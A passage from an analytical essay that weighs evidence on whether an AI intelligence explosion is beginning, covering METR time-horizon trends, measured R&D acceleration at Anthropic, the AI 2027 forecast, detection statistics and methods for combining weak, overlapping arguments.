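A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in a day and a half, because the people METR times have never seen the project before and are slower than someone who works on it every day. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

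### The starting year changes the forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for the longest horizon of any AI system, using three starting years. The last column of the table extends each trend from 12 hours, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to a work month of 167 hours. That is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | From 12 to 167 hours |
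|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days | 747 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 165.3 days | 497 days |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days | 337 days |

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one work month in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028. All three dates come from the same organisation and largely the same measurements.

The doubling time shrinks as the starting year gets later, which is consistent with accelerating growth, but a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would give much the same three numbers. When METR compared curves using models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Later starting years also leave fewer models to fit. METR had measured only 14 models with its new tasks, and its 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days.

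The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises smoothly with the time people need to do it. He found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

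GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. The leading systems crossed the easy stretch between those two releases, which would make progress look faster than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain why growth didn't slow afterward. The horizon rose from 60 minutes to 12 hours in about a year, doubling about every 100 days.

Suppose the probability of seeing doubling times this short is 80% if an intelligence explosion is beginning and 60% if it is not, because a better training method could also shorten them. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, which raises a 10% credence that an explosion is beginning to 13%.

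### Measurements near the edge of the test

The extrapolation also depends on the 12-hour starting point, which is much less certain than it looks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the doubling times in the January table are probably a little too short.

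After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects Opus 4.6 is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that a few of those tasks contain. Starting from the lower figure would add 65 days to the shortest forecast and 145 days to the longest.

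METR also changed the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

The deeper problem is that METR has few long tasks. In January, it had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so a forecast horizon of 167 hours is more than five times as long as any task METR had tested. From May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Earlier that year, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the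 main researchers behind the measure complained that many people overstate its precision.

An intelligence explosion beginning in 2026 would have pushed time horizons above 16 hours. METR had so few tasks of that length that it could hardly have told a sudden rise from a continuation of the trend, so the readings in that range have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. But it also reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations,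 its staff found none of them useful, and that the systems did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so this result bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than another high score on a coding test. The failure shows that AI systems can't yet replace researchers in choosing what is worth doing. But they might learn to within a year or two, and an explosion could begin while people still make those choices. Assuming the failure was 60% probable if an explosion is beginning and 80% probable if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.75.

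### A faster pace at Anthropic

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining the results of many tests into one score. The best score began to rise faster in 2024 and has risen at a fairly steady rate since, which suggests a single speed-up rather than continuing acceleration. But the index has the same weakness as chess ratings, because nobody knows how many points correspond to a doubling of the research an AI system can do. It also can't include systems that companies have not released. A steady rise is perhaps 50% probable in the early stages of an explosion and 75% probable otherwise, so it should slightly lower one's credence in an explosion.

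METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually good access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range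 of 1.5 to 2.8. El Louadi's claim that the record contained no inflection point dates from November 2025, a month after the point from which METR measures this acceleration.

The figure of 1.9 depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration never happened, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

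In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi points out that the case for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate, which would be poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. Zvi thinks the newer internal models rule this out. But people inside Anthropic are best placed to check, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

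ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He explained the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

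### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An intelligence explosion also requires AI to be the cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

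In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the company's. The estimate isn't good evidence of an explosion, whether or not it is accurate. If employees really did 12 times as much work and the pace of progress only doubled, most of what limits progress must be something that AI doesn't speed up, such as the computing power for experiments. If the polls were badly wrong, people who use AI all day can't judge its effect.

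METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but said that it was not confident and had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. Thorstad's objection that a single remaining obstacle can hold back the whole process therefore still applies.

Given these doubts, METR's findings might be 80% probable if an explosion were beginning and 30% probable if it were not. The 30% allows for a one-off gain from better tools, a baseline that was too low, and errors that outsiders can't detect. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2.7, which raises a credence of 10% to 23%. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These expectations came from people who doubted an explosion, which is a reason to think that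 30% isn't far too low.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had already passed that figure. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

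Anthropic found a large speed-up in its pace, by a factor of 1.97. Whether the factor is 1.97 or 2 may determine which of the company's safety rules apply, but the difference does not matter to a forecaster when the range runs from 1.3 to 3.

The rise across three published estimates of the speed-up comes at least partly from better information about the same year, so it would be a mistake to treat them as three successive speeds showing acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9, all within about six weeks. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

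### Research automation at OpenAI

Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running AI coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Its staff were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks.

Running time measures how much researchers use AI, not how much research gets done. An agent that spends three days on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends three days making a discovery. OpenAI noted that it had more computing power than before and that people still had to direct the work. Heavy use of agents would be almost certain in an intelligence explosion, but it would also be likely if agents were merely cheap and helpful. If those probabilities are 95% and 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2.

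Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI has measured the length of the real research tasks that its agents complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks that tests favor clear-cut problems because researchers can only automatically score what they can specify in advance, while real work is messy.

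This seems right about the level of ability. METR's tasks are easier than real research, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 12 hours of a researcher's job. Naam's data are weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because employees give harder work to better agents, as OpenAI says its staff did, and harder work lowers the success rate. The measured horizon could therefore stay almost flat while the agents improved. The data also cover only four months. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data of the same quality, so his comparison can't show whether Anthropic, which seems to have accelerated most, has the same problem.

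His finding still counts against an explosion, because AI systems about to take over AI research should be getting visibly better at real AI research. If growth this slow were 50% likely when an explosion was beginning and 75% likely otherwise, a 10% credence that one was beginning would fall to 7%.

### AI 2027 as a forecast from a curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Its authors presented it as one plausible course of events, and none of them gave 2027 as their median date. But they supported it with a forecasting model, one version of which extends METR's 80% horizon until AI becomes a "superhuman coder", much faster and cheaper than any human engineer.

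The authors gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth, and a similar probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their horizon started at 15 minutes and their first doubling took 4.5 months. On the second curve, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite before 2030, whatever its starting length. The formula guarantees such a date regardless of the data, as did the hyperbola that predicted doomsday in 2026.

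The shape of the curve can affect a forecast more than anything the forecasters know about AI. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while his fellow forecaster chose six weeks. On the accelerating curve, AI reaches a six-week horizon after 29 months and a 10-year horizon after 37 months, so a threshold 80 times as high adds only eight months. With exponential growth, the same difference adds more than two years. These figures leave out a further step in the model, which lets AI speed up its own development and brings all the dates forward.

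Critics objected that the authors had no particular basis for the 10% and had allowed for no uncertainty in it or in the starting horizon. The authors expected acceleration because, among other reasons, horizons had grown faster since 2024 and someone who can manage a one-month project may need few extra skills for a two-month one. They also argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point if such a system is possible. That last argument is sound, but it can't be used to estimate the date. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, agreed to drop one of the arguments, and released a new version of the model that included uncertainty about the 10%, but he did not accept the broader objections to the method.

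The forecast can be partly checked against METR's later measurements. The 80% horizon for Mythos in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. Starting from April 2025, the accelerating curve reaches that level in June 2026 and the exponential one in August 2026. The seven-month doubling time METR published in 2025 would have put it in May 2027. So far, both curves have been much more accurate than an extension of METR's published trend. But they are only two months apart at this point, less than the measurement uncertainty, so the result is no evidence for the accelerating curve, which leads to infinity.

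People disagree about how accurate the scenario has been since then. Zvi thinks METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic puts reality several months ahead of it, while Naam finds that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks is far behind it. Both could be right, because a company could improve its models faster than the scenario assumed while they remained much worse at messy work than it assumed. If the scenario is on schedule, that is some evidence that its authors understand AI progress, but weaker evidence for the events they placed in 2027, since most of what happened up to 2026 would also have happened if progress then levelled off.

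### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues ask how much data an observer would need, under ideal conditions, to distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same if growth is steady, but shrinks by a constant percentage with each improvement if growth is accelerating. Because the waits are random, a few short ones in a row can also occur under steady growth, so they don't prove acceleration.

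The evidence builds up slowly at first and then quickly. Each improvement adds a small amount, ℓ, to the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, the two possibilities differ by kℓ, and the information in the next wait grows roughly with the square of that difference. Adding up the squares over n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements an observer needs is therefore about

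n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration, z is 1.645.

Suppose that each improvement makes AI software 10% better. With the central estimates of research returns that Chan, Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors used, ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of 1.1, or 0.037. The fraction is 3.19/0.111, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. The exact calculation gives 30. A positive result would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95/0.05, or 19.

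The answer depends on the size of the improvements. The next table gives the exact numbers from Li and colleagues and how much faster progress would be by the time the observer could tell. The last column gives the average time left until the model reaches infinity.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to reach them | Pace by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the original | 10.1 months |
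| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

An observer can recognise an explosion while most of the time is still left if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few large ones, the evidence isn't good enough until the explosion is nearly over. Li and colleagues stress that the figures in months illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts.

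Li and colleagues also made the task as easy as possible. Their observer knows the original rate of improvement, how much each improvement would speed up the next, and when the acceleration would have begun. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and decides once, at the end. Someone who checked after every improvement would raise more false alarms. If the original rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect it.

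Observers can't reliably count improvements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. The problem is worse in AI research, where a promising change to a training method may turn out months later to have done nothing.

The ideal case gives a useful comparison for METR's findings at Anthropic. In the model with 10% improvements, the pace reaches 1.9 times its original level after about 17 improvements, well short of the 30 that the observer needs. The formula implies that even an ideal observer would be wrong about a quarter of the time at that point, so a verdict of "accelerating" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3. With 1% improvements, the same observer could already distinguish acceleration from steady growth at that pace. The test only compares those two possibilities,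 so a company that had doubled its pace once, and would never do so again, could easily be judged "accelerating" too.

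## Combining several weak arguments

The measurements of recent AI progress have likelihood ratios between roughly 0.7 and 2.7, and most of the other evidence about the singularity is no stronger. No single piece would settle the question, but enough weak evidence can justify a confident conclusion. However, a forecaster can easily count the same fact several times by mistake when a growth curve, a survey and a mathematical model have a common source.

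### When weak evidence adds up

Suppose someone with a credence of 10% in an intelligence explosion makes four observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/9

Odds of 16 to 9 correspond to a credence of 64%. But if the four observations are newspaper reports of one experiment, the other three add no evidence after the first, because anyone who has read it should expect them. The odds then rise only to 2 to 9, or 18%.

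Most real cases fall between these two. The forecaster then has to estimate how probable each observation was, given the ones before it. If the first observation has a ratio of 2 but each of the other three has a ratio of only 1.2 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio is about 3.5 and the credence rises to 28%.

Independent observations can still agree because they measure the same thing, as two accurate thermometers do. But the thermometers' agreement is misleading if both hang in direct sunlight, because the sun can make both readings wrong.

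Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who once worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of a venture capitalist who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good, and impressive people are joining the field. A financial bubble could explain all four signs. Suppose each sign has an overall probability of 80% if the company will succeed and 40% if it will fail, giving each a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a bubble, which would produce all four signs either way, and that the signs are independent if there is no bubble. The four signs together then have a ratio of only 1.6, and raise a 10% credence in success to 15%, whereas one sign alone would raise it to 18%. Without a bubble, a bad company would almost never show all four signs, so seeing all of them is mainly evidence of a bubble.

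Excitement about AI could have the same effect on forecasts of a singularity. It attracts investment, makes researchers more optimistic and brings in talented people, whether or not an explosion is coming.

### Which arguments about the singularity overlap

In the discussion under *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky suggests listing the events behind an argument as plain facts, without labels such as "outside view". He wanted to show how little we can learn about self-improving AI from farming, but the same exercise also helps us spot events that we have counted twice.

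| Arguments | What they share |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster's doomsday curve, Kremer's and Roodman's models, Hanson's growth modes | Estimates of early population |
| METR's trend and the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* | METR's time horizons |
| The forecasts of Chan and colleagues and the detection times of Li and colleagues | The standard model of research and the same estimates of its returns |
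| Surveys of researchers, expert panels and Metaculus | Reactions to the same AI releases, and sometimes to one another |
| Three estimates of Anthropic's speed-up | One company's internal data |

In the first row, Hanson's growth modes and the doomsday curve are rival descriptions of much the same history. This is easy to miss because the growth modes look like a historical analogy and the curve looks like an extrapolation. If growth comes in separate exponential modes, the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity means nothing. But both descriptions include the past acceleration of growth, so a forecaster should count that acceleration only once.

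Some arguments that seem to be of different kinds also share an author. Davidson wrote about explosive economic growth, estimated a base rate for AGI and co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, so a blind spot of his could affect all three. The September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors contains a causal model, a report that AI writes most of the code at leading companies, and a warning from prominent experts. Someone who classifies these as mechanism, measurement and expert opinion may forget that they come from one paper.

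Shared assumptions are the hardest to notice. Ten models might all predict infinite growth and all leave out generation time, the delay that Ord emphasises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Their agreement would be weak evidence, because that omission could produce the same result in all ten.

Sceptics can double count as well. Population stopped following the doomsday curve because birth rates fell, and that fall may also explain why economic growth has been steady for so long. Treating the failed forecast and the steady growth as two separate signs that acceleration has ended would partly count the same fact twice.

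Some of the evidence seems to come from separate sources. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies depends on archaeology, while estimates of the returns to AI research depend on publications and software performance. Both bear on whether more researchers bring faster progress, and a mistake about ancient Tasmania would not cause a mistake about machine learning. It is therefore reasonable to multiply their likelihood ratios, though both are close to 1 when the question is what machines will do.

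The correction for shared evidence can be large. Ten independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a credence of 10% to 87%. If the ten arguments rest on only four independent facts, each with that same ratio, the credence would rise only to 36%.

### Sinick's many weak arguments

Sinick used to look for one relatively strong argument on every important question, and his opinions kept changing as he learned more. He came to think that people with more reliable opinions relied on many weak arguments that supported the same conclusion.

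Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more, that well-paid jobs in finance and software require the skills, and that conventional wisdom agrees. Each argument has a plausible reply, such as that the graduates were more able and might have earned more anyway. But if each reply has an independent 50% chance of defeating its argument, there is less than a 2% chance that all six replies succeed. Sinick settled on a lower confidence in the claim, about 90%, partly because some of the replies overlap.

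That 2% is the chance that no argument survives, not the chance that the claim is false. If only one argument survives and its likelihood ratio is 1.5, the claim gains very little support.

Sinick sets the weights by judgement. He lists arguments on both sides, considers them together, and thinks that four to eight are usually enough. He applies the same approach to reference classes in *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, where he recommends asking how many unrelated classes two cases share instead of relying on one class. A forecaster who did this for the singularity would consider failed prophecies, growth modes and major inventions together. This would improve on reference class tennis only if the forecaster didn't keep adding similar classes until one side won.

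The method fails when people collect arguments selectively. Weak arguments are easy to invent, and someone surrounded by believers will hear more of them for the believers' side. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere suspects that this has happened in debates about AI. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI was dangerous, while people who found the idea absurd usually moved on to other things. Fellow forecasters discussing the problem compared it to Christian apologetics, whose defenders have an answer to every common objection because few opponents work on the subject full-time.

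Sempere was writing about extinction, but the arguments for an intelligence explosion came largely from the same community. The imbalance is probably smaller now that Thorstad and others have published detailed sceptical cases. A forecaster can also reduce it by writing down what each side would predict before looking for evidence, which makes failed predictions harder to leave out.

### Karnofsky's sequence and cluster thinking

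Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways to reach a decision. Someone using sequence thinking breaks a question into parts within a single model, takes the best guess for each part, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Someone using cluster thinking works out what each of several perspectives implies about the question and weighs the answers against one another.

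He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how much good each dollar does, then cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95% to allow for various doubts. Together these cuts reduce the estimate 8,000-fold, but the space charity can still win if the thinker values space colonisation highly enough. A cluster thinker gives that calculation little weight because it is so uncertain, and notes that expert opinion and the record of similar charities favour vaccination.

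Karnofsky weights each argument by its robustness, which he describes roughly as the odds that a view would survive more information and thought. An uncertain argument therefore has limited influence, no matter how extreme its conclusion. For example, Roodman's model puts the chance that output never explodes at 1 in 10⁶⁹, but a cluster thinker would give the model no more weight than if the figure were 1 in 100.

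He recommends cluster thinking for decisions, and points out that it can lead to a choice without producing a belief about each part of the question. A forecaster who wants a credence has to adapt it, perhaps by capping the likelihood ratio of any argument that depends on an untested model. The cap is a crude allowance for the chance that the argument is faulty.

Such a limit can suppress the one argument that is right. Fermi's calculation about the reactor contradicted every earlier reading of the neutron count, and it deserved far more weight than the readings. Karnofsky's method allows this if the forecaster recognises that the calculation is robust, which can be difficult. He admits that he was slow to accept several ideas, including some views on global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much research was behind them. He values sequence thinking for producing new ideas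 and for prediction in radically unfamiliar situations, and a singularity would be one.

Cluster thinking also often includes what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality", which requires better support for stranger conclusions. This is sensible, because most strange predictions are wrong. But someone who starts with a credence of 1% because the singularity sounds strange should not also discount each argument for that reason, since they would be counting the same strangeness repeatedly.

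### Muehlhauser's model combination and adjustment

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, proposed a compromise between inside and outside views in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). A forecaster takes several reference classes, weights them by relevance, combines their predictions and then adjusts the result using knowledge of causes. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and the diner's general liking for Asian food all favor a Thai restaurant. But if the diner has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they can adjust the prediction for its effect, which the combined evidence doesn't include.

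Nobody can weight reference classes for the singularity by their track record, as a diner can weight restaurant guides by how well they have predicted good meals. Suppose three reference classes imply probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a combined estimate of 20.5%, but reversing the weights gives 37%. Choosing the weights is therefore almost as controversial as choosing a single reference class, although comparing the results at least shows how much the estimate depends on the weights.

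Averaging can also be the wrong operation. Suppose four forecasters start at 10% and each makes a different one of the four observations with a ratio of 2. Each arrives at 18%, so their average is 18%. If the observations are independent, someone who knew about all four should be at 64%. A simple average is about right when the forecasters have all seen the same evidence, but too cautious when their evidence is separate.

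Bayesian model averaging is a formal statistical method that weights each model by how well it predicted the data. *Model averaging and mixing*, a chapter on combining physics models, warns that it works only if one of the models is true. If they are all wrong, as models of world growth since the Stone Age surely are, more data tend to push nearly all the weight onto whichever one fits best. A commenter under Muehlhauser's essay cites experiments in which researchers predicted better by giving weight to combinations of models instead of assuming that exactly one was correct. Those researchers could check their predictions, though, and fitting the past well is less useful when the next growth mode may have different causes.

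The adjustment brings back the problems of the inside view. Muehlhauser supports the adjustment with the example of individual computer processors. The outside view was that their speeds would keep rising as they had for decades, while an inside view based on heat and energy use implied that the trend would break around 2005. It broke in 2004. After a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, someone checked the industry's published roadmaps for Muehlhauser and found early descriptions of the obstacles and warnings that speeds might stall between 2003 and 2005. He found no prediction that they definitely would, and the roadmaps continued to include speed targets that turned out to be far too high. The example therefore favours the inside view, but less strongly than it seems in hindsight.

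### Chains of premises and lists of routes

Some arguments for a singularity require every premise to be true. For example, *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. If "substantial" and "good" both mean 60%, the chance of both is 36%. The second probability should assume that the first claim is true.

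Alexander Kruel, a critic of the same institute, argues in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* that a dangerous intelligence explosion is "strongly conjunctive", meaning that it requires many things to be true together. He lists five premises:

1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of building AGI.
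5. People will develop AGI quickly.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Kruel adds that there are many more premises, which would lower the chance further.

But the first three premises are nested, because anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. Kruel has a good reason to distinguish them, since half a gram of antimatter could match the Hiroshima bomb but would take 2 billion years to produce, by the estimate he cites. Still, someone who gives these premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% should give all three together 50%, not the 21% that comes from multiplying them as if they were independent. Kruel's formula is correct, since it is the probability that all five premises are true, but a reader who fills in five separate numbers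 could easily multiply them by mistake.

The last two premises are also stronger than necessary for an explosion. One system could improve itself explosively even if most would not, and even if people had taken a century to develop AGI.

Other people answer that the singularity can happen in several ways, so the failure of one route proves little. Forethought distinguishes gains in software, chip technology and chip production, which gives three possible routes. If each had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 49%. But all three need AI systems that can do the research. Suppose there is a 40% chance of getting such systems, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 35%. Adding more routes that need these systems cannot raise the total above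 40%.

Both ways of presenting the case can lead to errors, because people hesitate to assign a probability as high as 99.5% to a plausible step or as low as 0.5% to a plausible route. The table shows the result of giving every step 90% or every route 10%, and treating them all as independent.

| Number of steps or routes listed | All steps hold | At least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
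| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Describing a step in finer detail should not change its probability. If a step with a 90% chance is split into 20 smaller ones, each needs a probability of about 99.5%, given those before it, to keep the total at 90%. Splitting a route with a 10% chance into 20 variants should likewise leave their total at 10%. A sceptic's list of obstacles has the same bias as a believer's list of routes, since 20 independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of stopping the singularity, would together have an 88% chance of stopping it.

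Sempere discusses this dispute using Joe Carlsmith's breakdown of AI catastrophe into steps. Nate Soares argued that such breakdowns make the total probability too low. Sempere thinks Soares may be partly right, but that catastrophe may also really require several things to happen. He objects to people in his social circle who treated the bias as a reason to ignore the low estimate, and recommends giving some probability to both explanations. This seems right, and it applies to a singularity too. The bias is a reason to check the probability of each step, but the estimate still has to include every necessary step.

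A chain can also be too short, because leaving out a premise amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute's case for the danger of AI skipped important steps. The institute assumed that AGI would pursue a goal of its own rather than only offer suggestions, as route-planning software does. GiveWell's essay gives another example from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Robin Hanson supported it with ten premises, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. At 80% each, their combined probability is about 11%. If one of them had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the combined probability would fall to less than one in 700,000.

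In the discussion of *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, one commenter replied to Kruel that the dispute was a false dichotomy. Any such claim can be written either as a list of routes with several steps each or as a list of steps with several ways to complete each one. The logic is correct and provides a useful check. If a forecaster estimates 10% from the steps and 60% from the routes, at least one estimate must be wrong.

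Realistic cases combine conditions that must all hold with alternatives of which only one is needed. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) writes that a fast AI catastrophe requires a superintelligent system, once it appears, to either already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and that several further conditions must also hold. If there is a 30% chance that the system already has the knowledge, and a 40% chance that it acquires the knowledge quickly if it doesn't, the knowledge condition has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. Treating the two alternatives as successive steps would wrongly give 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

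### When the concepts change along the way

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the words in the premises are too vague. Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts, especially for events ten or thirty years away. His example is the argument for a land value tax, which looks sound and has persuaded many people but leaves out the problem of measurement. The argument is that the supply of land is fixed and its owner does not create the site's value, so taxing that value should not discourage useful activity. But someone has to measure the land's value separately from the value of everything built on it, and this could introduce inefficiency.

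"AI does AI research" has a similar weakness. It is already true if it means that AI writes most of the code, but the feedback loop requires AI to do whatever currently limits progress, which may include choosing experiments. A forecaster could accept "AI will soon do AI research" in the first sense and "if AI does AI research, progress will accelerate" in the second. The forecaster might reasonably give each premise a 90% probability, but however probable the premises are, they don't imply that progress will soon accelerate, because they use the phrase in different senses.

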